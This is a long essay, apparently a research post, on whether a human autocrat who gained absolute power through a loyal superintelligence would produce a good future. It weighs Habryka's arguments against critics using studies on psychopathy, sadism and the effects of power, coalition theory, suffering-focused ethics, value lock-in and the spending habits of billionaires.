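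That last reason is strongest when the AI advises him. If the AI extrapolates his volition instead, he need not go through the pain of learning the truth himself. The researchers suggest that some fanatics might agree to an impartial inquiry if told that more knowledge could only confirm a correct belief, but warn that fanatics are good at explaining away contrary evidence.

Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to have it extrapolate everyone's values rather than obey the terrorists' own commandments. Althaus and colleagues reply that fanatics could steal the technology without becoming humble.

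Habryka thinks this picture of fanatics is a caricature. He says a huge share of people in fanatical movements mellow or give up their beliefs when their surroundings change. In his view, most religious fundamentalists are fundamentalists because the people around them are. He particularly objects to the researchers' estimate that the world has 500 million to a billion fanatics, because he thinks almost nobody is as closed to evidence as their description implies.

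Habryka seems right about the number, which comes mainly from counting people who support violence for a cause, many of whom could change their minds. But his point about surroundings is less reassuring when the fanatic is an autocrat, who can choose his friends and imprison anyone who argues with him. He is therefore less exposed to the influence of friends that may lead a follower to mellow. One of Habryka's critics adds that an ideology can last a very long time if its believers control their social world, and that for some people nothing is more painful than admitting they were wrong.

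### Whether hatred would burn itself out

Habryka accepts that a ruler might torture his enemies for eternity, and calls this the strongest argument he has heard against his view. But he doesn't think it would ruin the future, because the ruler could torture thousands of enemies on the old Earth and still leave the rest of the universe to people with good lives. To do harm on a cosmic scale, the ruler would have to create new people to torture, and Habryka thinks very few people would want that.

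One commenter imagines a man who hates Bob so much that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as anyone can, the man can only hurt him more by making copies of him. Each copy relieves the man's anger for a moment, so he keeps making more. Habryka replies that this sounds like "a dysfunctional loop" rather than something people would endorse if they thought about it. Another commenter agrees and suggests that a lot of hatred comes from feeling unsafe or from feeling worth less when someone else does well, both of which a superintelligence could help with.

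The first commenter agrees that some people would recognise the compulsion and be glad to lose it. But others would protect their hatred because they would realise that Bob would suffer less if they got over it. Habryka's reply is convincing about people who wish they could stop hating, but it gives no reason to expect that everyone wishes this.

Some people's cruelty also doesn't depend on a particular enemy. A commenter suggests that someone who loves torture would want new victims and new kinds of torture, just as someone who loves art doesn't want artists to stop working. Habryka agrees that this would be a harder case but thinks such people are extremely rare, even among powerful people in authoritarian states. He puts the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3 percent and says reports of such cruelty usually turn out to be propaganda.

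The hell survey suggests that people who want suffering for the sake of justice may be more common. They could also do more harm than people with personal enemies. Althaus and colleagues argue that moral desires tend to take more resources to satisfy than selfish ones. An egoist might be satisfied with one or two galaxies, but someone who thinks that sinners must suffer may want them to suffer in every galaxy. Such a ruler could be kind to his friends and see himself as a good man.

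In May 2026, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* challenged Habryka's assumption that people who would stay cruel are rare. It very roughly estimates that 5 to 50 percent of people value the suffering of others for its own sake. The post argues that good people who could change themselves would use that power to stay good, while people who don't care about others would see no reason to start caring.

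It also describes people who would ruin the future without being cruel, and who might even be trying to help. A ruler who believes that death gives life meaning might make everyone mortal, and one who believes that life is suffering might decide to end all life.

Commenters on the post make lower guesses. One thinks fewer than 5 percent of people would want large-scale suffering after reflection, because otherwise the world would look very different. Another guesses that about 1 percent have more sadism than empathy once nothing threatens them. Nobody has measured this, and the guesses range from 1 to 50 percent, so they give little reason for confidence either way.

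### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a pattern of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and impulsive behaviour. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of the general adult population and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths. The figure fell to 1.2 percent when they used only studies based on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the most widely accepted test. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the figures also depend on the cutoff researchers choose.

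People who score high for psychopathy may still have some concern for others. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of one hand hurting or caressing another. Brain areas that usually respond to other people's feelings were less active in the offenders than in a comparison group. When the researchers told the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. This suggests some psychopaths can empathise but don't usually do so. The study was small, though, and a ruler who can empathise may not want to.

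Sadism is enjoyment of other people's suffering. In 2013, Erin Buckels and colleagues offered volunteers a choice of unpleasant tasks, such as cleaning toilets, putting a hand in ice water or killing bugs in a grinder, which was secretly designed to leave the bugs unharmed. About a quarter chose to kill the bugs themselves, and these people had the highest average scores on a test of sadism. In a second experiment, sadistic volunteers were willing to do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. So some people will make an effort to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them. But a burst of noise is much milder than torture, and neither experiment shows what these volunteers would want after a century of thought.

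In the hell survey, people with higher sadism scores were more likely to want hell, but the correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between people. Some signs of fanaticism correlated more strongly, at up to 0.37. Most support for hell therefore seems to come from something other than a taste for cruelty.

Habryka has looked into the research on psychopathy several times and found the evidence disappointing. He thinks researchers are too eager to find people who are entirely evil. He accepts that many people care nothing about *some* others, but doubts that anyone cares about no one, because most biological traits lie on a spectrum. A commenter replies that the spectrum could run from compassion through indifference to pleasure in someone's pain. Another mentions people who blackmail children online into hurting themselves and tell each other how much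 they enjoy it. Habryka suspects that a closer look would reveal other motives.

A man can love his daughter and still enjoy hurting prisoners. So even if hardly anyone lacks all concern for others, which may be true, that would not show that his prisoners were safe. Whether such people are more common among rulers is a separate question.

### Harm without hatred

A ruler can also do harm through indifference. The people who run factory farms don't usually hate chickens; they want to produce meat cheaply. A ruler who wanted food, labour or entertainment might care just as little about the welfare of the animals or digital minds that provided it.

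Habryka thinks a superintelligence would remove this problem by doing things more efficiently. The ideal cow for producing meat, he says, is a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing, or something more like a factory. He expects the ideal program for any other job not to suffer either, because animals evolved suffering for reasons that wouldn't apply to a mind designed from scratch for a different purpose. He extends this to people a ruler might create to admire him or lose battles to him. If the ruler cares only about what they do for him, the most efficient versions may have little capacity to suffer. If some suffering remained, even a tiny amount of concern would be enough for the ruler to avoid it.

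One commenter asks why the same reasoning wouldn't remove happiness. If a ruler wants admirers, the most efficient admirer may be a machine that claps and feels nothing. A universe of these machines would contain no suffering, but no flourishing people either. Habryka could answer that rulers value the happiness of their friends and children for its own sake, but not the suffering of their servants. This reply is fair for rulers who care about the happiness of many people, but not for those who mainly want an audience.

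A ruler may also want real animals rather than a substitute that can't suffer. Someone who likes to watch wolves hunt, for example, would not accept a vat of muscle cells instead. A ruler who loves wild forests may fill planets with them and not mind that the animals in them starve or that parasites eat them alive.

Even if the autocrat wants only efficiency, nobody knows whether the most efficient minds would suffer. Habryka's point about minute concern helps only if painless minds require almost no extra resources. A ruler who barely cared might give up a billionth of his resources to prevent suffering, but not a tenth.

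Better designs for future minds also don't help people who are already alive. Today's dictators need workers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep most of their subjects fed. Once machines do all the work, a ruler indifferent to his subjects has no such reason. A commenter expects Putin would still provide for ethnic Russians, because he probably cares about them slightly, but does not expect this of every world leader.

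### Weighing suffering against happiness

Suppose everyone agreed that a certain ruler would torture a thousand enemies forever and give a trillion other people wonderful lives. They could still disagree about whether this would be better than an empty universe. One of Habryka's critics would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physically possible. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* goes further and says that even humanity's CEV could do more harm than good if it made a universe of paperclips less likely, because a paperclip universe might contain far less suffering.

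Views like these are suffering-focused, meaning they give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. On the strictest versions, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so one permanent torture chamber would make the ruler's future worse than no future at all.

Habryka calls this kind of position "very confused". He asks whether someone would refuse an otherwise wonderful life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people probably wouldn't. But his opponent replies that the example assumes endless torture is no worse than many separate moments of pain added together, and that happiness for some people can make up for torture for others. In Habryka's example, the person who suffers also gets the wonderful life, while Bob gets only the torture.

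The critic who would prefer no future to a paradise with one victim is more flexible about people who already exist, because those people have goals of their own. The critic would accept some risk of terrible suffering if people chose it without knowing who the victims would be, and if anyone could opt out. A dictator would probably not let subjects make that choice or opt out.

For classical utilitarians, the answer depends on how bad torture is and how many people suffer it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day of torture cancels out a million happy days. A thousand victims would then cancel out the happiness of a billion people, or a tenth of a percent of the ruler's trillion people. With these numbers, a classical utilitarian would agree with Habryka that Bob's torture is dreadful but doesn't ruin the future.

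Now suppose the ruler thinks 1 percent of people deserve hell, as many participants in the survey did, and applies this to everyone he creates. Ten billion people out of the trillion would be in hell, and their suffering would outweigh everyone else's happiness by a factor of about ten thousand. Making the civilization larger wouldn't help, because the number of people in hell would grow in proportion. A classical utilitarian would then side with Habryka's critics.

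This also affects how rare such rulers have to be. If the alternative were an empty universe, a classical utilitarian who used these numbers should reject any ruler with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of building such a hell. But if a day of torture cancelled out only a hundred happy days, even the future with hell would have a total value close to zero, and a small risk of it would matter much less. Habryka is at least 90 percent confident that Putin's extrapolated volition would not be terrible. That might be plenty with the second set of numbers, but with the first it would be enough only if almost none of the remaining 10 percent consisted of hells that grow with the population.

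## What kind of person gains absolute power, and what does power do to them?

A trait that is rare in the population can be common among dictators. If one person in a hundred enjoys cruelty, and those people are unusually good at gaining power or unusually keen to have it, a ruler may be much more likely than his subjects to enjoy cruelty. Power might also make an ordinary person worse.

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that evil people are more likely than others to end up leading autocratic countries, but he thinks the link is limited because the climb to the top selects mostly for competence. His best guess is that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would make him the worst person in a typical group of ten. Habryka also thinks the job forces dictators to do much of what they do, so their record makes them look worse than they are. He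 doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of generals who plot against him.

### What it takes to stay in power

Habryka bases his second reason on *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. They start from the fact that every leader depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support he can't do without. In a democracy it includes millions of voters, but in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, police chiefs and businessmen. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that leaders want above all to stay in power, and work out the cheapest way to keep the coalition loyal.

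Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend. He could hand out cash to his supporters, or he could give the whole country clean water, which each citizen values at $1,000 a year. Whatever he feels about clean water, the better way to keep his supporters depends on how many he needs. If he depends on 500 people, cash is worth $2 million to each of them, and they would be furious to get water instead. If he depends on 5 million people, cash is worth only $200 to each, so water is the better choice. Water becomes the better choice once he needs more than a million supporters.

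How easily the ruler can replace his supporters also matters. Suppose 50,000 officers would gladly join his inner circle of 500. A member who helps a rival seize power has perhaps a 1 in 100 chance of a place in the new circle, because the rival needs only 500 people too. Members therefore have a strong reason to stay loyal even if the ruler pays them much less than he could and keeps the rest. In a democracy, a voter who changes sides has a much better chance of joining the winning coalition, so leaders have to spend more to keep support.

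Relying on a small coalition can also make a ruler violent. A few hundred people are enough to overthrow him, so he has to watch them all, and the most capable are the most dangerous. Frightening the public may take fewer resources than pleasing it. A ruler too kind to do these things may soon lose power to someone willing to do them.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need no coalition of supporters. As Habryka says, a Putin who no longer had to worry about staying in power would be quite different from the present Putin with more power. But coalition theory attributes the good behaviour of democratic leaders, as well as the bad behaviour of dictators, to their need for supporters. Bueno de Mesquita's example is Leopold II, who reigned over a reforming government in Belgium while his agents worked people to death for rubber in the Congo, where he answered to nobody. A ruler who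 needs no supporters has no political reason to terrorize people or to give them clean water. Coalition theory therefore makes a dictator's crimes weaker evidence that his values are bad, but it gives no evidence that they are good.

### Whether ruthlessness is part of the skill

One of Habryka's critics denies that competence and character are separate. People reach the top of a regime by stopping their rivals from working together, and the critic thinks this ability consists of traits that nobody could remove without changing the person. A skilled surgeon may be kind or unkind, but it is hard to imagine someone skilled at purges who trusts his friends. Stalin's paranoia, for example, was how he suppressed palace coups.

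Another critic thinks that people like Putin gained power mainly because they are callous, which is different from wanting others to suffer. Callous people may also be more likely to seek power. Anyone with a lot of power will hurt somebody, if only by failing to help, and a third commenter suggests that this is why many people are afraid of having it. People who don't mind hurting others have less reason to avoid it.

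A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose ruthlessness and success at gaining power both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.3. That is a weak link, since ruthlessness would account for only 9 percent of the variation in success. Someone with one-in-a-million success is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Multiplying by 0.3 gives an expected ruthlessness of about 1.4 standard deviations above average, near the 92nd percentile. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

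| Correlation | Expected ruthlessness, in standard deviations above average | Percentile | Chance of being among the most ruthless 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 68th | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 83rd | 8% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 92nd | 17% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 99th | 52% |

Habryka's guess that Putin is at the 90th percentile fits a correlation of about 0.27 with success. It also fits his claim that competence matters most. If competence correlated with success at 0.6, a typical ruler would be near the 99.8th percentile for competence and could still be near the 92nd for ruthlessness.

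But the average ruler matters less here than the extreme ones. With a correlation of 0.3, about one ruler in six would be among the most ruthless 1 percent of people, while about one in fifteen would be less ruthless than average. Habryka's 3 percent chance that Putin loves torture for its own sake fits the model if people who love it are the most ruthless 0.1 percent. If they are the most ruthless 1 percent, the chance rises to about 14 percent.

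The model may break down at the extremes. A man who is too ruthless may frighten his allies into removing him, and some dictators inherit the job. Making success even rarer changes the result little. With a correlation of 0.3, someone whose success is one in a hundred million would be near the 95th percentile.

Nobody has measured the correlation for dictators, but *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) studied something similar in ordinary workplaces. It measured dominance, a tendency to get one's way by being forceful, with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way". Among 179 employees in Europe, the 65 with real authority at work scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the rest. This is a correlation of about 0.15, which in the model would put the one-in-a-million ruler near the 76th percentile for dominance.

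Dominant people also cheated more. Kim and Guinote had 204 students roll a die in private and report the result, with more raffle tickets for higher numbers. Dominance had a correlation of 0.255 with the reported scores. The employees with authority cheated more than the others in a similar task, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for dominance and prestige. They suggest that powerful people may be dishonest because of the kind of people who seek power, rather than because power changes them. However, the estimated effect of power shrank by only about a sixth, so the study hardly rules out an effect of power itself. A willingness to have rivals killed is also much more extreme than bossiness at work, and it probably helps people get ahead in a dictatorship more than bossiness does in a hospital.

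In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used experts' ratings to compare the personalities of autocrats and other leaders who had run in elections around the world. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable, less emotionally stable, and more narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative. But the experts knew whom they were rating. Habryka warns that people tend to assume someone who is evil in one way is evil in every way, and the ratings could partly reflect that. The study also leaves out most absolute rulers, because they never face a real election.

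A president or the head of an AI company might suddenly have the chance to seize absolute power through a superintelligence, without having risen through a dictatorship. Whether they take that chance would reveal something about their character. Suppose that 10 percent of those who might get the chance are callous, and that half of these would take it, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. More than half of those who seized power would then be callous. This share would be lower if many decent people seized power because they feared that someone worse would do it first.

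### Means that become ends

Even someone who starts with ordinary values may not keep them. Imagine a young officer who takes power in a coup and jails his rivals' families to deter another coup. At first he hates doing it, so he tells himself that they deserve it. Twenty years later he believes it, and he despises anyone who would let them go. If a superintelligence then makes coups impossible, he no longer needs to jail the families, but he still thinks they belong in prison.

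One commenter argues that much of what is wrong with the world comes from this kind of change, and that many people come to value ruthlessness for its own sake. A ruler who values it this way may defend it even when it is no longer useful to him.

Habryka replies that ordinary principles of moral reflection work against this. People get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone differently, and try not to let accidents determine what they value. The officer might realise that he would not despise those families if his rivals had been less dangerous. But that would change his mind only if he cared that his contempt began as an accident. The ruler of Arvia could know that his patriotism was an accident of birth and still keep it.

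Habryka also argues that the competition for power excludes the most damaged people, because someone whose mind is full of obsessions can't do the job. A commenter replies that this holds only during the competition, since a man may control an obsessive hatred while he has rivals and give in to it once he feels safe. Premise 2 of the optimist's argument requires the ruler to be completely safe, but the safety that removes his need for cruelty could also remove his main reason for self-control.

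### Experiments on power

Studies of people who already have power can't easily separate the effects of power from what those people were like before. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning power at random, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school acted as leaders and decided how much money they and their followers would get. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Leaders could take another 50 points, which reduced their followers' combined payout by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a further option of taking 150 points, which reduced the combined payout by 180.

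Leaders with one follower and no extra option had an estimated 39 percent chance of choosing selfishly. The chance was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the extra option, and 78 percent with both.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3 percent chose a selfish option. The 168 students who became leaders then made decisions over 15 rounds, and some received more followers and options along the way. Among leaders who had said a responsible leader would not be selfish, 47 percent of those with little power never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more power. Students with honest personalities were less selfish to begin with, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power, which was strongest in leaders with high testosterone.

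The results may have as much to do with temptation as with power. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain, and with three followers sharing the loss, each lost only 20 points when the leader took 50. But real power also often brings bigger rewards and spreads the harm among more people, and absolute power would do so to an extreme degree.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) with 149 leaders at another European university, and only the extra option made a clear difference. Among leaders with one follower, 24 percent chose selfishly without it and 53 percent with it. Among those with three followers, the figures were 26 and 47 percent. So there is fairly good evidence that people take more when they can get more, but not that having more people under them makes them selfish.

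Another popular idea is that power makes people worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues made participants feel powerful or powerless, then asked them to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it from their own point of view, so that it looked backwards to everyone else.

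That result has not replicated well. The large project Many Labs 3 failed to reproduce it, according to *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and online. Only their American online sample leaned in the expected direction, and the combined result was compatible with no effect. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), including Galinsky, responded to doubts about experiments that ask people to recall a time when they had power. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, they argue that the effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. Even if they are right, such a fragile effect is weak evidence about dictators.

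Power might instead free people to act on the character they already have. Sturm and Antonakis's review *Interpersonal Power* (2015) describes this possibility as well as the possibility that power changes people. DeCelles and colleagues found support for the idea that power frees existing character in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes their experiment, in which students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

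This would be good news if the ruler were kind and bad news if the ruler were callous, so it would matter even more which kind of person gains power. But the experiment used the same kind of writing exercise that has had problems in other studies. Its result also conflicts with that of Bendahan and colleagues, who found that honesty gave no protection when the power and the money were real.

Power may also change how people see themselves. Mead and colleagues (2018) told each of 206 people that they had the best leadership score, but made only half of them the "boss" of a group task. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that being made boss increased narcissism. If leading a laboratory task can have this effect, decades of praise from frightened officials might increase narcissism much more.

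Studies that pool earlier research have found mixed results. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others, though the effect varied with how visible the helping was. *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status (respect from others) behaved more ethically. Power could be linked to unethical behaviour without making people less helpful, and part of that link could come from the kind of people who seek power.

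All of this is far from absolute power. In the second Swiss experiment, a selfish choice cost each follower at most about $1.20 a round. Leaders couldn't imprison anyone or invent new options, and after the experiment they went back to being students. None of them spent thirty years surrounded by people afraid to disagree with them, so the experiments could greatly understate what absolute power does.

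These games could also mislead in the other direction, because a leader could get more only by taking it from the followers. A ruler with a superintelligence could have almost anything he wanted and still leave his subjects rich, so he might stop taking things from them because he no longer gained by it. But if he had stopped caring what happened to them, great wealth would not make him care again.

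## Would a ruler who could have anything choose to reflect or to give?

A president with a loyal superintelligence can ask it to design a better palace. He can also ask it whether he should want a palace at all, but nobody can make him ask. The optimistic case depends on him asking questions like the second one, unless the AI acts on his extrapolated volition without consulting him. It also depends on him spending his enormous wealth on something better than palaces.

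### Wanting the good as such

Whether a ruler questions his aims depends partly on whether he wants whatever is good or only wants particular things that he believes are good. Suppose he is covering a continent with forest because he wants to, and he sincerely believes this is the best possible use of the land. His superintelligence then convinces him that cities would do more good. If he wants whatever is good, he stops planting, perhaps with regret. If he just wants forests, he keeps planting, because his belief that they were best was never his reason for planting them.

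A ruler who wants the good as such also has a reason to ask whether he is wrong about forests, while a ruler who just loves forests only has a reason to ask how to grow better trees. The first ruler is like Bob in Forethought's example, who wants to complain to the manager and so has a reason to find out who the manager is. Many people probably have both motives, so the result would depend on which is stronger.

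Some philosophers find the wish to do good as such rather cold. In Bernard Williams's example, a man can save only one of several people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her because he has worked out that morality permits it, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". She would hope that he saved her because she was his wife. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that wanting to do good as such has a bad reputation in philosophy, but they argue that a nearly ideal future may require some people to want this, since so few futures are nearly ideal that people are unlikely to reach one by accident. They and Williams could both be right, because love for particular people gives little guidance about what to do with a galaxy. The weak conclusion doesn't depend on anyone having this motive.

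MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people are trying to find out what is best. They observe that people don't generally act as if they might be profoundly ignorant about morality. People want more of what they already like, including their own power. This is only an impression, but it is hard to think of many politicians who contradict it. A ruler could still acquire the motive later. On strong forms of moral realism, reflection might itself make him want to do whatever is best, but he would first need some other reason to start reflecting, such as boredom or curiosity.

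### How a ruler could stop short

A ruler may never choose to reflect. According to a commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks there is a good chance that Putin wouldn't use new technology for deep reflection. The commenter finds this plausible and thinks Putin would be quite ordinary in this, because many people in Britain, the United States and Switzerland have no interest in it either. Another comment points out that people dislike changing their minds, and that Putin might not listen if an AI said something that sounded weird or implied he was bad.

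A vain ruler might think he was reflecting when he wasn't. One commenter suggests that narcissists find real reflection painful and would retreat into increasingly extravagant admiration. They could spend centuries considering how much they deserve while believing they were growing wiser.

A ruler who does want advice can choose whom to ask. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. People may be able to choose superintelligent advisers in the same way, because developers could train them differently and give them different personalities. Suppose the ruler tries twenty. One questions his decision about the forests every morning, and he switches it off within a week. A year later he has kept the one he enjoys talking to. He no longer hears criticism, even though he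 never set out to avoid it and the adviser has never lied to him.

He could also allow unlimited reflection as long as certain beliefs stay fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention environmentalism, particular religious views, and an overwhelming concern for biological humans or for one group of them. Such reflection can still do good. For example, a ruler who refuses to question his faith might study its scriptures and learn that they never required him to jail heretics.

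But reflection can also make the ruler worse. Suppose he will not question his belief that only biological humans matter. He feels uneasy when his digital servants beg for rest, so he gives them Sundays off. Then he reflects and notices that his unease conflicts with his belief. Because he won't give up the belief, he lets go of the unease and makes them work Sundays again.

A ruler who reflects freely may still reject the person he would become. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to buying a birthday present for a partner. The buyer may strongly suspect that they would spend the money differently after countless years of moral reflection, because they could no longer justify treating their partner's interests as special. Most people would buy the present anyway, and few would think less of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would see their idealized selves as undesirably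 alien. So a ruler who rejects a future self that has stopped caring about his country would be acting quite normally, though with much larger consequences.

Finally, he could make his present values permanent. One commenter on Habryka's essay says this would be rational for Putin according to his current values. To see why, suppose the ruler scores possible futures out of 100 by how well they satisfy his present wishes. If he keeps those wishes, his superintelligence can give him a future that scores 100. If he reflects, there is a 30 percent chance that he will want something else and create a future that scores only 40 by his present wishes. His expected score if he reflects is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, which is 18 points lower. Reflecting gains him nothing to offset this loss, because the AI can already tell him the best way to get what he wants now.

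The calculation reverses if he wants the good as such, because he then scores futures by how good they really are. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his present values are mistaken, and that a future based on mistaken values would be worth 40. Locking in his values is then worth 82, while reflecting is worth 100 if it reliably corrects the mistake. Two equally intelligent rulers who use the same probabilities can therefore have reason to make opposite choices about whether to reflect. A ruler might also reflect for less lofty reasons, such as being unsure what he wants or enjoying learning about himself.

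### Whether centuries would change him

In the comments on his essay, Habryka says he has trouble imagining that a man like Putin would never change. He considers Putin competent and thinks he clearly understands the value of intelligence and information. Putin probably doesn't want to die, so he could improve himself as slowly as he liked, over centuries or millennia. Habryka doubts that Putin would ever decide to become stupider, so he expects every improvement to last. He thinks someone would have to "actively optimize for stagnation" to stay the same for that long.

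Unlikely events can become likely over a long enough time. Suppose something, perhaps a bereavement or an argument with a grandchild, has a 2 percent chance each decade of making the ruler seriously question his values. He would then have about a 13 percent chance of going a thousand years without questioning them, and almost no chance of going ten thousand.

But he also has all those decades in which to lock in his values. If he is as likely to lock them in as to question them in any given decade, there is an even chance that he locks them in first, and extra time can't help after that. If he is four times as likely to lock them in, he has about a 20 percent chance of questioning them first. He might also commit his resources too early. If he sends machines to distant galaxies in his first year with orders to build forests, a change of heart five hundred years later may come too late to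 stop many of them.

One commenter objects that Putin could gain intelligence and understand the world better without reflecting on his values, since people tend not to be very interested in such reflection and Putin may not be either. Another expects him to clear the plaque from his brain and take drugs that sharpen his thinking, but doesn't expect this to give him "a sudden flash of compassionate insight". Habryka replies that he wasn't talking about compassion, only about Putin making himself much smarter.

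His reply still leaves the optimist to explain why a ruler would question his own aims. A ruler could study physics, strategy and psychology for five hundred years just to get more of what he wanted at the start. His studies might make him question his aims, but they needn't, and many brilliant people never question theirs.

Habryka is still probably right that staying the same would take effort. People seldom want the same things at seventy as they did at twenty, even if they never examined their values. A ruler who lived for a thousand years would probably change a great deal unless he took steps to prevent it. But this kind of change can go in any direction. The officer who came to despise the families he had jailed also changed over the years without reflecting.

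Habryka accepts that in most scenarios where Putin gains power, the outcome would probably be much dumber than carrying out Putin's extrapolated volition. He says his argument covers only the scenarios where a powerful and largely aligned AI keeps Putin from making stupid mistakes.

### The argument from abundance

A ruler who never examines his values might still do a lot of good if he gave most of his wealth away. There is a respectable economic argument that he would. The more a person spends on himself, the less he gains from spending more; a tenth palace adds less to his life than the first. But if he cares about strangers at all, feeding the millionth hungry family may matter to him as much as feeding the first. So once he is rich enough, he should prefer to spend any extra money on other people.

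MacAskill and Moorhouse express this as a formula in which satisfaction from personal spending levels off and satisfaction from giving doesn't. In one simple version, a ruler has total wealth W, spends c on himself and gives away g, so that c + g = W. He tries to make this sum as large as possible:

a·ln(c) + b·g

Here a measures how much he cares about his own comfort, and b measures how much he cares about each unit he gives away. The logarithm, ln(c), means that each doubling of his personal spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. When he is already spending c on himself, one more unit adds about a/c. One more unit given away always adds b. He should therefore spend on himself until a/c has fallen to b, which happens when c = a/b, and give away everything else. (If his total wealth is less than a/b, he keeps all of it.)

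Suppose a = 1,000 and b = 1. This ruler is fairly selfish, and he gives nothing away until he has spent 1,000 units on himself. But he never wants to spend more than that, however rich he becomes:

| Total wealth | Spent on himself | Given away | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

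A more selfish ruler would still give, but only once he was richer. If he cares a thousand times less about others, so that b = 0.001, he keeps the first million units for himself. With a trillion units, he still gives away 99.9999 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who make decisions in a world with advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now, so even a very weak wish to help others could determine how nearly all their wealth is used.

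But g doesn't have to stand for gifts. Suppose the ruler doesn't care about strangers but likes shrines to himself, and each new shrine pleases him as much as the last. If g is his spending on shrines, the formula and the numbers stay the same. With a million units of wealth, he spends 1,000 on his own comfort and the remaining 99.9 percent on shrines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give other examples of selfish wishes that need never level off. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for him as 1,000. He might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself, or more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that most resources would go to the wishes that are slowest to level off, but see no guarantee that those wishes would be kind. A ruler's wish for sinners to suffer in every galaxy need never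 level off either.

Even a ruler with real concern for others may give them nothing if that concern has to compete with such a wish. Suppose he likes both helping strangers and building shrines. Each unit he spends on strangers is worth 1 to him and each unit he spends on shrines is worth 1.01, however much he has already spent. He spends about 990 units of his million on himself and the rest, about 99.9 percent, on shrines. The strangers get nothing, even though he values helping them only about 1 percent less than building shrines.

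Real people are rarely so single-minded, which partly supports the optimist's view. The ruler may want everyone alive to be comfortable and then lose interest in helping them further. He would value the first few units of resources he gave to strangers far more than another shrine, so he would make them comfortable before he went back to building. That would be enough for the weak conclusion but not the strong one.

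### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires offer a rough test, since they can already buy nearly any comfort. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. If that wealth earns 5 percent a year after inflation, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

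The $50 billion is an estimate, because nobody publishes a worldwide total for billionaires' giving. According to the research firm Altrata, people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, a figure that The Drum's *How to understand the charitable giving of the ultra-wealthy* (2024) also reports. Billionaires hold about a quarter of this group's wealth. If they also make about a quarter of its donations, they give between $40 billion and $50 billion.

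Forbes (2026) counts 3,428 billionaires with a combined $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports Altrata's estimate of $15.1 trillion. At 5 percent, the Forbes total would produce about $1 trillion a year and the Altrata total $755 billion.

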